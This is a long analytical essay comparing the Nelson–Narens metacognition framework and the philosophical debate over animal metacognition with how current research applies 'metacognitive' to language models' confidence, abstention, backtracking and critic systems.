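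The evidence for stored self-knowledge is reasonably good. Atkinson and colleagues trained a model to choose washing machines for invented characters, and it came to describe the characters' tastes accurately. Information about how people in general feel about noisy washing machines could not have produced those descriptions.

It is harder to tell whether Binder and colleagues' modified GPT-4o had a dynamic model. Its predictions tended to follow its new behaviour, so they drew on more than stored facts. But if it made them by simulating its own reply, it did not need a model of the process, because it could run the process itself. Nelson and Narens's example of a "mental simulation" is therefore a little misleading in such a case.

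One way to test for a running estimate is to compare ratings from before and after an attempt. A solver who learns from the attempt should usually discriminate better afterwards. In Cao and colleagues' study, Gemini 3 Flash discriminated slightly less well after its attempts than before. With only 100 problems, the drop could be chance, but there is no sign that the attempt improved the estimate. The model may have gained information from the attempt but also lost some accuracy by overrating its finished answer, as Gemma did when it could see its first choice.

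The line-break experiments are more encouraging. Steyvers and Peters suggested in 2025 that language models may not form a separate evaluation of their own processing unless a prompt asks for one. Kumaran and colleagues found a confidence signal before any request for a rating, which is some evidence against this. However, they swapped the signal only between different questions, so it may have represented the question's difficulty, or how well the answer fitted the question, rather than how the model's attempt had gone.

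Improvement from training doesn't settle whether a system has a dynamic model either. Steyvers and Peters describe work in which fine-tuning rewarded models for giving a listener an accurate idea of their uncertainty, which made them better at conveying when they were likely to be right. But a model could earn that reward by learning which topics it is bad at. Its ratings would then improve even if each one was the same before and after the attempt.

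As people practise, they seem to rely less on general difficulty and more on their own experience, as students did over four rounds of study in Koriat and colleagues' work. Researchers could look for the same shift in a language model by giving it a series of similar problems and asking it to forecast its success before each one. Since its weights stay fixed, anything it learns along the way must come from the conversation. If the conversation includes its marks, a lower forecast after eight failures in ten shows only that the model can read a score, so a more telling test would leave the marks out.

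A long task makes it possible to test whether the estimate changes before there is any answer to check. Suppose a model has spent an hour on a programming job and the tests that failed at the start are still failing. A fixed estimate of the project's difficulty would not change, because the project looks the same as it did at the beginning. With a running estimate, the model's confidence should fall as the hour passes without the expected progress. A suitable control would be to give a fresh copy of the model the same unfinished project without the record of how long the work had taken.

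## Whether a meta level must represent thoughts as thoughts

When a model spends an hour programming, its running estimate of how the work is going could be about the program ("this program probably won't pass its tests") or about its own attempt ("my attempt to fix it is failing"). In Principle 2, Nelson and Narens state that the meta level models the object level, but they do not specify in what terms.

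A *metarepresentation* represents a mental state as a mental state. In *Comparative Metacognition* (2019), the philosopher Peter Carruthers and the psychologist David Williams argue that metacognition requires something of this kind. They contrast the thought that the left-hand line is longer, which is about a line, with "I am uncertain whether the left-hand line is longer", which is about a state of mind. They allow for a weaker version, in which a creature might represent its own uncertainty without having the concept of uncertainty. Similarly, someone who sees a shadowy shape in the forest can think "that might be dangerous" without recognising it as a bear. But the representation must still be about the uncertainty, just as the thought in the forest is about the bear.

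The philosopher Joëlle Proust disagrees. In her view, metacognition is the control of mental activity through feelings and feedback, and it needs no concept of mind.

### Two traditions that cite the same authors

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science traces the dispute to two traditions. The child psychologist John Flavell, who coined the word "metacognition" in the 1970s, treated it as a form of social cognition. On this view, children understand their own minds with the same ideas they use to understand other people, so they can't be metacognitive until they can attribute mental states, at around age five.

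The other tradition began in 1960, when George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram described behaviour as a set of feedback loops. In one such loop, a student tests herself on the capitals, studies the ones she missed, and repeats this until she misses none. She doesn't need the idea of a memory to do this. The encyclopedia puts Nelson and Narens in this tradition.

Yet both sides of this debate cite Nelson and Narens. Carruthers and Williams cite the 1990 chapter for the view that a metacognitive process must be about another process as well as above it. Proust (2019), in *From Comparative Studies to Interdisciplinary Research on Metacognition*, uses a 1992 paper's definition, which mentions only controlling and monitoring one's own cognitive activity. Each side can find support in the framework because Principle 2 requires a model, while Principle 3 requires only flows of information.

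### Carruthers's argument from monkeys

The dispute has centred on animals, which can't say what they are thinking. In a typical experiment, a macaque judges whether a pattern of pixels is dense or sparse. A right answer earns food, and a wrong one delays the next trial. The monkey can also touch a symbol to go straight to the next trial. Most macaques skip more often as the patterns get harder to judge, and some researchers concluded that they are aware of their own uncertainty.

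Carruthers has argued against this conclusion since 2008. His argument has four premises:

1. Monkeys decline trials more often when the trials are hard.
2. An animal whose beliefs and desires vary in strength would make the same choices without representing its own mind.
3. A process is metacognitive only if it represents another mental process. Controlling one is not enough.
4. If a simpler explanation predicts the same behaviour, the behaviour is not evidence for the richer one.

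It follows that declining hard trials doesn't show metacognition.

Graded beliefs and desires could explain when a monkey answers and when it skips. Suppose it dislikes a time-out one and a half times as much as it likes the food, and doesn't mind skipping. By the payoff formula used for Koriat and Goldsmith's students, it should answer only when its chance of being right is above 60%. So it answers "dense" if a pattern looks 80% likely to be dense, but skips if the likelihood is 55%. These beliefs and desires are all about the pattern, the food and the wait.

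Capuchin monkeys provide some support. They did not skip sensibly in the original task, and researchers took this to mean that capuchins, unlike macaques, are not capable of metacognition. Carruthers and a colleague suggested that capuchins might simply be less sensitive to risk. When Beran and colleagues made the task riskier by offering six choices instead of two, the capuchins began to skip adaptively. By the same formula, an animal that dislikes a time-out half as much as it likes the food should skip only when its chance of success is below 33%. A guess succeeds 50% of the time with two choices, but only 17% with six. The result would also fit an animal that is aware of its uncertainty but doesn't much mind it, so it is stronger evidence against the supposed divide between the species than against monkey metacognition.

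Memory experiments seem harder to explain this way, because what varies is inside the animal. Hampton showed monkeys an image and, after a delay, let them choose whether to take a test on it. They declined more often after longer delays. Carruthers, in *Two Concepts of Metacognition*, replies that a monkey could follow the rule "take the test only if X was on the screen", where a memory image supplies X. If the memory image has faded, the monkey has no X to use in the rule, so it declines without needing to monitor its memory. The simpler of Yamato and colleagues' two networks worked similarly, because the state of its memory fed directly into the decision to decline.

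The argument depends heavily on its premise about what counts as metacognitive, which Carruthers and Williams defend with examples. Attention controls perception, and part of the attention system constantly checks unattended sights and memories for anything relevant, but nobody calls attention metacognitive. Attention responds to what the perceptions are about, such as a snake in the grass, and doesn't represent them as perceptions.

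### Why human explanations don't settle it

People who take the monkeys' test skip in similar patterns and say they skipped because they felt uncertain. Carruthers and Williams accept that uncertainty caused the skipping but doubt that awareness of it did. People are used to explaining behaviour by mental states, so they would offer this explanation afterwards whether or not they had noticed their uncertainty at the time.

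Carruthers predicted that if skipping doesn't depend on metarepresentation, people who find it hard to attribute mental states should still skip well but be worse at judging their own confidence. Nicholson, Williams, Carruthers and colleagues tested this in 2019 with autistic adults and a matched group. The autistic group did as well as the matched group on a skipping task modelled on the animal experiments, but worse on explicit judgments of confidence. In both groups, the correlation between people's performance on the two tasks was close to zero.

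A correlation near zero can also arise when a task is a poor measure of how people differ, so the contrast between the groups is better evidence. But that contrast is also compatible with there being two kinds of metacognition, one of which doesn't involve attributing mental states. Carruthers and Williams concede that this is possible but say there is little reason to believe it. They add that anyone who does believe it must stop treating the monkeys' ability as a first step towards human self-awareness.

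### Proust's reply

Proust accepts that there are two kinds of metacognition. *Conceptual* metacognition uses beliefs about oneself, such as "I'm bad at geography". *Procedural* metacognition uses feelings that arise from doing the task, such as a feeling of ease or of being wrong. These feelings depend on features of the processing, such as how quickly an answer starts to form and how many alternatives come to mind. An animal or a person learns from success and failure how far to rely on these feelings. Proust argues that whether metacognition requires metarepresentation is a scientific question and should not be settled by definition.

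Proust's evidence includes a study of infants too young to talk about their minds. Goupil and Kouider hid a toy in one of two boxes while children of 12 or 18 months watched, then drew a curtain for a while. The children pointed to a box and searched it, but the toy was in a hidden pocket that they couldn't reach. How long they kept searching depended on both the length of the delay and whether they had pointed to the correct box. Proust argues that if memory strength alone drove the search, only the delay should have mattered.

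Kepecs and colleagues trained rats to judge which smell dominated a mixture. The reward came several seconds later, and a rat could stop waiting and start again. Even for the same mixture, the rats' willingness to wait differed between right and wrong choices. The activity of about 20% of the neurons recorded in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead, predicted whether the choice was right and did not simply follow the expected reward.

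These experiments are strong evidence against the theory that animals merely learn how much reward each stimulus brings. They are much weaker evidence against Carruthers's view, since he doesn't hold that theory. The same mixture can smell different to a rat from one trial to the next, and two equally old memories can differ in strength. In the earlier example of the drifting dots, with a noise of 1, the person's impression is on average 1.29 away from zero when she answers correctly and 0.53 away when she is wrong, even though the dots are the same. An animal with only a first-order belief would therefore also wait longer after a right choice. The neurons might encode the strength of that belief, which Carruthers distinguishes from desire.

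In another experiment that Proust cites, monkeys earned tokens for correct judgments and lost all of them after an error. Before judging a pattern, they could cash in their tokens, though this brought a time-out. They often did so when uncertain. Cashing in didn't spare them the difficult pattern, so a simple dislike of hard patterns can't explain the choice. But the monkeys could have been weighing the tokens at stake against the chance of an error, just as Carruthers's monkey does.

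### The charge that everything becomes metacognitive

Carruthers objects that Proust's account counts too many processes as metacognitive. The body keeps its balance by predicting and correcting its own movements, so if prediction and feedback were enough for metacognition, balancing would also be metacognitive.

Proust answers with two restrictions. First, the activity must have an informational goal, such as remembering or working something out, whereas balance normally serves movement. Second, the monitoring must produce conscious feelings that the whole animal or person can act on or ignore, whereas the corrections that keep someone upright are automatic. Proust therefore requires less conceptual ability than Carruthers does, but more consciousness.

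Carruthers and Williams disagree less with Proust about curiosity. A monkey that hasn't seen which of two boxes contains food will look before choosing. Carruthers and Williams say that the content of its curiosity is a question about the world ("where is the food?"), not a wish to end its own ignorance. Proust replies that something must register the gap in the monkey's information, and asks whether the monkey detects only that something is missing or measures its uncertainty against a threshold. If it measures its uncertainty, she thinks, the two accounts may differ mainly in vocabulary.

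In 2022, Carruthers accepted that some animals probably represent their own mental states in a simple way. He distinguishes *model-based* metacognition, which relies on at least a simplified model of one's own mind, from *model-free* metacognition, which represents a mental state without one. He gives two likely cases of the model-free kind. Curiosity and failed memory searches may involve a signal that means "unknown", and decisions about whether to make a mental effort may depend on a signal of how hard the mind is already working. He still denies that the skipping experiments show metacognition.

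Carruthers uses "model" more narrowly than Nelson and Narens do in Principle 2. He means something like a theory of how minds work, whereas they mean a representation of the object level's current state. A signal of mental effort that rises and falls with the work could therefore be model-free in his sense and still be a very small dynamic model in theirs. *Supra-personal cognitive control and metacognition* (2014) sets a similar boundary by defining metacognition as control that uses a representation of some property of a cognitive process, which excludes ordinary control without requiring a concept of mind.

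### Choosing a strategy without noticing

Lynne Reder and Christian Schunn's work poses a different challenge to Proust's insistence on conscious feelings. They argued in 1996 that people choose their mental strategies through implicit learning and memory, without awareness. In a passage that Koriat quotes, they describe the rapid feeling of knowing as an implicit process in which activation flows automatically.

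Spehn and Reder (2000), in *The Unconscious Feeling of Knowing*, describe one of the experiments behind this claim. People read stories and judged whether statements about them were plausible. For one group, 80% of the plausible statements had appeared in the story, so searching memory for an exact match usually worked. For the other group, only 20% had appeared, so they usually had to reason instead. Response times showed that the groups relied on memory search to different degrees. When the figure changed to 50% for both groups, their response times became very similar. Participants reported no awareness of the percentages, any change in them, or their own strategies. They assumed that they always searched memory first, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Implicit vs. Explicit (or unconscious vs. conscious) Strategy Adaptivity*.

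People might have noticed the change briefly and forgotten it by the time anyone asked, but Spehn and Reder doubt that such a fleeting experience would deserve to be called conscious. Awareness may still help people adjust. In a later experiment by Reder's group, people solved puzzles by one of two methods, and the more successful method changed partway through. The 37 people who didn't notice the change shifted their choices by an average of 17 percentage points, while the 18 who did notice shifted by 44. The experimenters didn't control who noticed, so the larger shift may have caused people to notice rather than the reverse.

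This is hard to reconcile with Nelson and Narens's methods, which relied on people's conscious reports, even though they allowed that those reports might be distorted. Reder's participants had nothing to report. The framework's definitions are less restrictive than its methods, since monitoring is a flow of information and Principle 3 does not require anyone to be aware of it.

Koriat takes a middle position, in which feelings of knowing have unconscious causes but conscious effects. A person may not realise that a question's familiar wording has made her feel that she knows the answer, but she can still consciously decide to keep searching. Spehn and Reder reply that monitoring could just as well produce an unconscious output that influences an unconscious control process. They leave open whether to call this metacognition. If the word implies awareness, they say, strategy choice belongs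 to a larger class of control processes that includes metacognition.

### A language model that declines a question

Suppose a language model says "I don't know" to a question it would probably have got wrong, as models often did in the abstention study. *Metacognition* (2012) describes a decision about one's own answer as second-order behaviour, but points out that it may rest entirely on object-level information, such as how clear the evidence was.

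Carruthers's argument also applies, with little change, to a model that declines to answer. The model can do this without representing its own thoughts as thoughts, as long as it finds no answer likely enough and treats a wrong answer as worse than none. Saying "I don't know" doesn't show that it represents them, because people also explain their choices by citing mental states that may not have caused them.

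He would need evidence that declining uses the same resources as attributing mental states, since he thinks that people know their own minds by turning this ability on themselves. Researchers could disrupt whatever a model uses to work out what other people know, and compare the damage with that from an equally large disturbance elsewhere in the model. If the model's confidence ratings got worse but it declined as sensibly as before, the result would match that of the autistic adults, and declining would look first-order. If both got worse, declining would probably depend on metarepresentation. Showing that a model's confidence predicts which questions it declines would not be enough, because a first-order estimate of the answer could drive both. Nicholson and colleagues found a different kind of correlation, between how well different people did on two tasks.

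By Carruthers's later standard, a signal meaning "unknown" might be enough for model-free metacognition. The signal would have to mean the same thing whether the model didn't know a date or a capital city, and it would have to lead the model to search or decline to answer.

Proust would ask whether the model declined because of feedback from its own attempt to answer. She endorses Hampton's rules for testing this in animals. The rules require a task that experimenters can score, on which success varies, and a further response that regulates and improves performance on the task. The abstention study meets these conditions, though the improvement was modest. Hampton's rules also exclude decisions based on cues in the environment, the animal's visible hesitation, or competition between the options on display.

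That last exclusion is a problem for the abstention study, where abstaining was one of the listed options. The model may have picked it only because the others were less attractive. A better test would make the model accept or decline each question before seeing the options, and check that the question's wording alone couldn't explain its choices. Proust also expects a metacognitive agent to keep adjusting its confidence as it succeeds and fails, which a language model in ordinary use could do only within a conversation.

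Even if a model passed these tests, Proust might not be satisfied, because the tests don't show that it has conscious feelings. She attributes such feelings to animals partly because their brains resemble ours and partly because emotions evolved to keep bodies in a stable state, and neither reason applies to a language model.

On Reder and Schunn's account, declining is a choice of strategy that requires neither feelings nor a report, and the test is whether the choice follows the strategy's record of success. Researchers could give a model a long series of questions and let it answer each one from memory or with a look-up tool that finds the right answer 80% of the time at first and 20% later. To pass, the model would have to shift towards memory as the tool got worse, without being told to. If it shifted and then said that it had used the same strategy throughout, it would be in the same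 position as the people who read the stories.

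## What is left out when a model's behaviour is called metacognitive

Carruthers and Proust each define metacognition, though they disagree about what it requires. Research on language models often lacks a definition. In their July 2026 survey, Liu and colleagues found that the word has no settled meaning in the field and often refers to simple reflection on an output, followed by revision.

Definitions of metacognition in models differ in substance. Li and colleagues mean a model's ability to evaluate its competence from its internal representations, while Lv and colleagues mean assessing whether a model knows something. Lu and colleagues define "metacognitive confidence" as a model's belief that it knows a claim, whether or not the claim is true. Fleig-Goldstein's "meta-reflection" is the ability to maintain performance by changing strategy when task demands change. A model that gives sensible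 confidence ratings but never changes its approach might meet Lv's definition but not Fleig-Goldstein's. A model that changes its method whenever it sees an error message might meet Fleig-Goldstein's but not Lv's.

Liu and colleagues include all these uses, which is reasonable for a survey. But to know what a particular result shows, a reader has to find out which parts of the 1990 framework it involves.

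### Answer probabilities and refusals

The simplest candidate for metacognition is the probability a model assigns to its own answer. Steyvers and Peters treat such probabilities as implicit signs of metacognition and compare them to how rats wait longer for food when they are more confident in a decision.

Comparing the model to the rat leaves out control. The rat itself decides how long to wait, but when a model gives "Helsinki" a probability of 80% and "Turku" 20%, a researcher reads those numbers from the output, and nothing else in the model has to respond to them. The probabilities are also part of the answering process, so perfect calibration would show that the object level is good at estimating which answer is right, but not that a second process is monitoring it.

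Another method, known as P(true), comes closer to the Nelson–Narens framework. The model answers a question and is then asked, in a separate prompt, whether the answer is true. Its confidence is the probability it gives to "true" rather than "false". This adds a second process that evaluates the output of the first, but the evaluation may depend only on the written answer, and it is not used to control the first process.

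Declining a question is at least an action. MetaMedQA, a medical benchmark that Liu and colleagues describe, tests whether models recognise questions they can't answer. Some questions contain fictional concepts, and others are malformed or have altered answer options.

These questions may not all test the same ability. A doctor who spots a malformed question may be using her knowledge of medicine without monitoring her memory. She may reject a fictional disease because she has no memory of coming across it. Nelson and Narens suggest that people's very fast "no" answers may work this way, and cite the psychologists Kolers and Palef, who called it "knowing not". A language model could do the same, or it could react to a name that doesn't look like the name of a disease, and an overall score can't show which. As in the abstention experiments, the only control involved is withholding an answer.

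### Backtracking

Reasoning models look more promising because they can change their approach before they finish. A model may write "wait, that can't be right", abandon one line of argument and start another. If those words reflect a detected problem, this is control during the task. But they may instead be a stylistic habit learned in training.

The evidence in the survey is mixed. Lu and colleagues found that reflective passages often had little effect on a model's confidence, although one would expect a model that had just found a mistake to become less sure of the conclusion it was heading towards. They also found that flawed reflection could reinforce errors. Marjanović and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 could not judge even something as simple to monitor as the length of its own reasoning. However, two smaller models that learned from R1's outputs had reliable internal estimates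 of how far through their reasoning they were. A model may therefore have information about its progress that it doesn't report.

Backtracking may also achieve less than it appears to. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* cites a study by Luo and colleagues in which models that started with a poor approach seldom recovered, so their accuracy was nearly 20% lower. The study calls this the "prefix dominance trap". It suggests that control is weak, but not necessarily absent, since a student can also notice that a method is failing and have nothing better to try.

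Researchers could test whether backtracking depends on monitoring by planting an error in some reasoning traces and leaving others correct. If the model wrote "wait" equally often in both, the word would not indicate that it had detected anything. If it wrote "wait" more often after errors, it would be checking the text, though perhaps without private information about how it had produced that text.

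### Prompts for reflection and labels for skills

Sometimes the user asks the model to reflect. According to Liu and colleagues, Advani found that such prompts could harm reasoning models with fewer than about 7–9 billion parameters, which corrected some of their errors but introduced new ones.

A reflective prompt determines when a model checks its answer, regardless of how the model has judged that answer, much as a teacher might tell a whole class to check all their work. The model's own monitoring can then affect only what it changes during the check. Comparing accuracy before and after the prompt also reveals little about that monitoring, because the model might recognise a wrong answer and replace it with another wrong one.

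Labelling problems by skill involves even less monitoring. Didolkar and colleagues had models name the skills needed to solve mathematics problems and then apply those skills. Steyvers and Peters suggest using such tasks to develop metacognition in language models. But a label such as "modular arithmetic" describes the problem, so it would be equally correct for any solver and would not change if the attempt went badly.

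Skill labels have a place in the 1990 framework because the student's "metacognitive library" rates her study strategies separately for each kind of item. A label identifies the kind of item, but she also needs the ratings to choose a strategy. Another project by Didolkar and colleagues comes closer to such a library. It gives reasoning models a "behavior handbook" of useful steps from earlier solutions, which reduced the number of tokens they used without reducing their accuracy. The handbook can improve control, but its knowledge comes from past tasks and includes no information about how the present one is going.

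### Levels as separate model calls

Some researchers assign the levels to separate runs of a model. *Knowing When to Critique* (Hou, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes MetaCrit, a system that uses four runs. A generator answers the question, a monitor assesses the answer, a critic examines the reasoning, and a synthesiser writes the final response. The monitor is not allowed to rewrite the answer, so MetaCrit separates monitoring from control more clearly than many systems do. Using GPT-3.5 Turbo, it scored 94.12% on the TruthfulQA benchmark, 4.8 points above the strongest system it was compared with.

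The monitor receives only the question and the finished answer. Hou and colleagues designed it this way because models tend to favour their own work, but this also gives the monitor no more information than an outside marker would have. The critic's comments go to the synthesiser and not to the generator, so they change the final response but not the process that produced the first answer.

Hou and colleagues list the monitor under "Object-Level Agents" in one passage and describe monitoring as a meta-level activity in another. Under the relational definition, a process's level depends on what it monitors and controls, so the label does not change the monitor's level.

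### What each use keeps

The table compares these uses with the assumptions of the 1990 framework and the requirement of simultaneous operation that Nelson and Narens added in 1994. "Yes" means the use includes the feature, "no" means it lacks it, and "untested" means the feature may be present but the evidence described here doesn't show it. The last two rows cover the retry system that Cao and colleagues built around Claude Sonnet 4.6 and MGV's written specification.

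| Use | Informed by the current state | Control | Change to the process itself | Simultaneous operation | Model held only by the meta level | Dynamic model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer probabilities, Steyvers and Peters | no separate monitor | no | no | no | no | no |
| Declining a question, MetaMedQA | untested | output only | no | untested | untested | untested |
| Backtracking, Lu and Marjanović | untested | yes, if not just a habit | yes | yes | untested | untested |
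| Reflective prompts, Advani | untested | shared with the user | no | no | untested | untested |
| Skill labels, Didolkar | no | yes, if they guide the method | yes | no | untested | no |
| Separate calls, Hou and colleagues | through the answer's text | output only | no | no | yes | no |
| Retry rule, Cao and colleagues | untested | yes, outside the model | yes, on the next attempt | no | untested | partly |
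| Algorithm for study, *MGV* | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |

Simultaneous operation is missing most often, from six of the eight uses. The dynamic model is missing or untested in six as well. Only MGV is marked a clear "yes" for the dynamic model, and MGV is a specification. The retry system is marked "partly" because Sonnet rates each new attempt, but the ratings may reflect the problem's difficulty rather than how the attempt went. Most studies record one judgment per question, which can't show whether an estimate changes as the work proceeds.

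*Agentic Cognitive Depth* criticises retry loops because they usually revise one answer and leave the rest of a long task unregulated. It calls for a separate layer that monitors and controls the whole run, but it proposes to score "metacognitive monitoring" from behaviour alone, using measures such as calibration and whether an agent notices failures without a prompt. The proposed tests vary in difficulty and include some impossible tasks. An agent with a good but fixed sense of difficulty could do well on many of these tests without monitoring its own work.

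### Old terms with new meanings

In *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*, Cao and colleagues use "judgment of learning" for what the 1990 chapter calls retrospective confidence. A student who answers "Helsinki" and says she is 90% sure is expressing retrospective confidence. If she says on Monday that she will still know the answer on Friday, she is making a judgment of learning, which can be wrong even if her answer is right.

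Predictions of future memory and ratings made after answering are different judgments, which matters when readers compare studies. Huff and Ulakçı asked GPT models to predict their own future memory performance, which is a judgment of learning in the original sense, and Liu and colleagues report that the models largely failed. In Cao and colleagues' study, accuracy rose with the post-answer ratings for most models. A reader who treated the two judgments as the same might conclude that the newer models had acquired an ability that Cao and colleagues never tested.

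Cao and colleagues also ask for a "feeling of knowing" before the model attempts a problem. The original term usually refers to an answer that a person has failed to recall. Nelson and Narens do also describe a quick feeling of knowing that comes before any search of memory, which they compare to the decision of a *Jeopardy!* contestant, who must signal before producing the answer. But the contestant is judging whether she can recall something, whereas a model facing a hard mathematics problem must judge whether it can work something out.

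The scoring also differs, because researchers normally test people's feelings of knowing only on questions those people failed to answer, while Cao and colleagues include every problem, from easy successes to hopeless failures. A wider range of difficulty makes it easier to tell right answers from wrong ones, so their AUROCs can't be compared directly with the figures for people.

Hou and colleagues use "feeling-of-knowing signal" for the monitor's assessment of a finished answer, while another paper calls an assessment made after the answer a "judgment of learning". Such an assessment fits neither term's original definition.

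The term *monitoring* has also broadened. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* counts choosing strategies and deciding how much computation to use as "metacognitive monitoring", but Nelson and Narens would call these control. An agent that knew it was failing but carried on could therefore get a low score for monitoring even though it monitored itself well.

"Metacognitive prompting" has at least two meanings. Hou and colleagues describe a method by Wang and Zhao that takes a model through several stages of introspection. In other work that Liu and colleagues review, the prompt describes the model as having good metacognition. This made the model's expressed uncertainty match its internal uncertainty more closely, but the prompt specifies no monitoring procedure.

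### The 1990 chapter as an algorithm

Oh and Gobet's *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* turns Flavell's theory and the 1990 chapter into step-by-step procedures in order to identify what reasoning systems lack. They argue that systems which generate an answer and then check it leave out the monitoring that should come first. They report no experiments and say that some details are their own interpretation. The differences between their procedures and the chapter show how much a designer has to add, and sometimes change, to implement the framework.

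In MGV's study procedure, the learner repeats a cycle in which she rates every item she has left, divides her time among them, studies them, and then judges how well she has learned each one. After the first round, she makes a feeling-of-knowing judgment about every item before study and a judgment of learning afterwards. In the 1990 chapter, the type of judgment depends instead on whether the learner can recall the item. She makes a judgment of learning if she can and a feeling-of-knowing judgment if she can't.

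The learner's time is divided in inverse proportion to her ratings:

time for item *j* = total time × (1/rating of *j*) / (sum of 1/rating over all items).

Suppose she has an hour for Paris, Helsinki and Ouagadougou, which she rates 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. The rule gives them about 5, 9 and 46 minutes. In the first cycle the ratings are ease-of-learning judgments, and the rule agrees with Nelson and Leonesio's finding that people spend longer on items they expect to be hard. In later cycles the ratings are feelings of knowing, and the rule conflicts with Nelson and Narens's report in the chapter that after people failed to recall an answer, they tended to study it for longer if their feeling of knowing was stronger.

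MGV's formula for the norm of study, the degree of mastery the learner is aiming for, also has a problem. It multiplies the target score by one plus the expected loss from forgetting. With a target of 90% and an expected loss of 20%, the norm is 0.9 × 1.2 = 108%. The learner drops an item only when her judgment of learning reaches the norm. If that judgment is a probability of being right on the test, it can't exceed 100%, so she never drops the item.

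Part of the problem is that the 1990 chapter defines a judgment of learning as a prediction about a future test but also uses it to measure current mastery. A student can reasonably aim for more mastery than she needs to recall an item today, because extra practice helps her remember it weeks later. But a prediction about the test already allows for forgetting, so if she also raises the norm, her target level of mastery, she counts the forgetting twice.

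MGV also separates study from monitoring more sharply than the chapter does. It sets the time for each item in advance and judges the result afterwards. Nelson and Narens allow a student to monitor her progress while she studies an item and to stop when her judgment reaches the norm.

When searching memory, MGV keeps two tallies, one of evidence that the answer is there and one of evidence that it isn't. Oh and Gobet attribute this idea to Nelson and Narens. It is sensible, because having no evidence differs from having evidence that one doesn't know. But in the chapter, a person stops searching once her feeling of knowing no longer exceeds a threshold, whereas in MGV she searches more intensively if both tallies are low.

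Nelson and Narens say that a person might lower her confidence threshold if nothing better comes to mind, but they don't say by how much. MGV lowers it exponentially, and Oh and Gobet acknowledge that this is their own reading. Their main text and appendix give different formulas. With a starting threshold of 80% and a decay rate of 0.1, three failed searches lower it to 49% by the main text's formula and 33% by the appendix's. A person who was 40% confident in an answer would therefore still withhold it under the main text's formula but give it under the appendix's.

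Later tests of MGV gave mixed results. Liu and colleagues report that Oh implemented the scheme and found that it helped reasoning. Hou and colleagues compared MGV and three similar schemes with MetaCrit. They report that the more elaborate schemes fell further below a simple instruction to think step by step on adversarial questions. Neither result tests the 1990 framework itself, because both also depend on what the designers added to it.

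### Whether the omissions matter

All this may seem pedantic, since Nelson and Narens offered their framework as a way to organise research and expected others to fill it in. They wrote that any component could have more or less detail, and saw no need to decide in advance what the most detailed level would be. Their own experiments usually examined one part at a time, so a study that measures only a language model's confidence is no more defective than an experiment that measured only people's feelings of knowing.

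Many practical claims need only part of the framework. If a doctor wants to know how far to trust a model's diagnoses, she needs its stated confidence to match its accuracy on cases like hers. As long as the cases stay similar, she doesn't need it to have a dynamic model of its own reasoning. MetaCrit would get the same score on TruthfulQA if nobody called its monitor metacognitive, and Cao and colleagues' system would make the same retries if its ratings had a different name.

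An omission matters when the conclusion depends on the missing part. Liu and colleagues suggest that better metacognition might let researchers ask models about their beliefs, goals and thought processes instead of relying on complex analysis of their internals. That would work only if the models' reports were informed by their current state. Success with reflective prompts or separate critics doesn't show that they are, because both methods can work using only text that anyone could read.

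The lack of a dynamic model matters when conditions change during a task. For example, an agent may be compiling a report from a database that starts returning out-of-date figures halfway through. If the agent's confidence is based on how difficult such reports usually are, it will be as confident at the end as at the start. Evaluators could not have predicted this from its good calibration on earlier reports.

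Loose definitions also cause trouble when people combine results. Liu and colleagues report that larger models generally do better on measures of metacognition. Sha and colleagues found that, on digit-manipulation tasks, the smallest reasoning models in some families were the best at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. Advani found that reflective prompts could harm small models. Sha and colleagues measured discrimination, whereas Advani measured the results of revision, and a small model may be able to tell that its answer is wrong without being able to write a better one. If both abilities are called "metacognition", the two findings seem to contradict each other.
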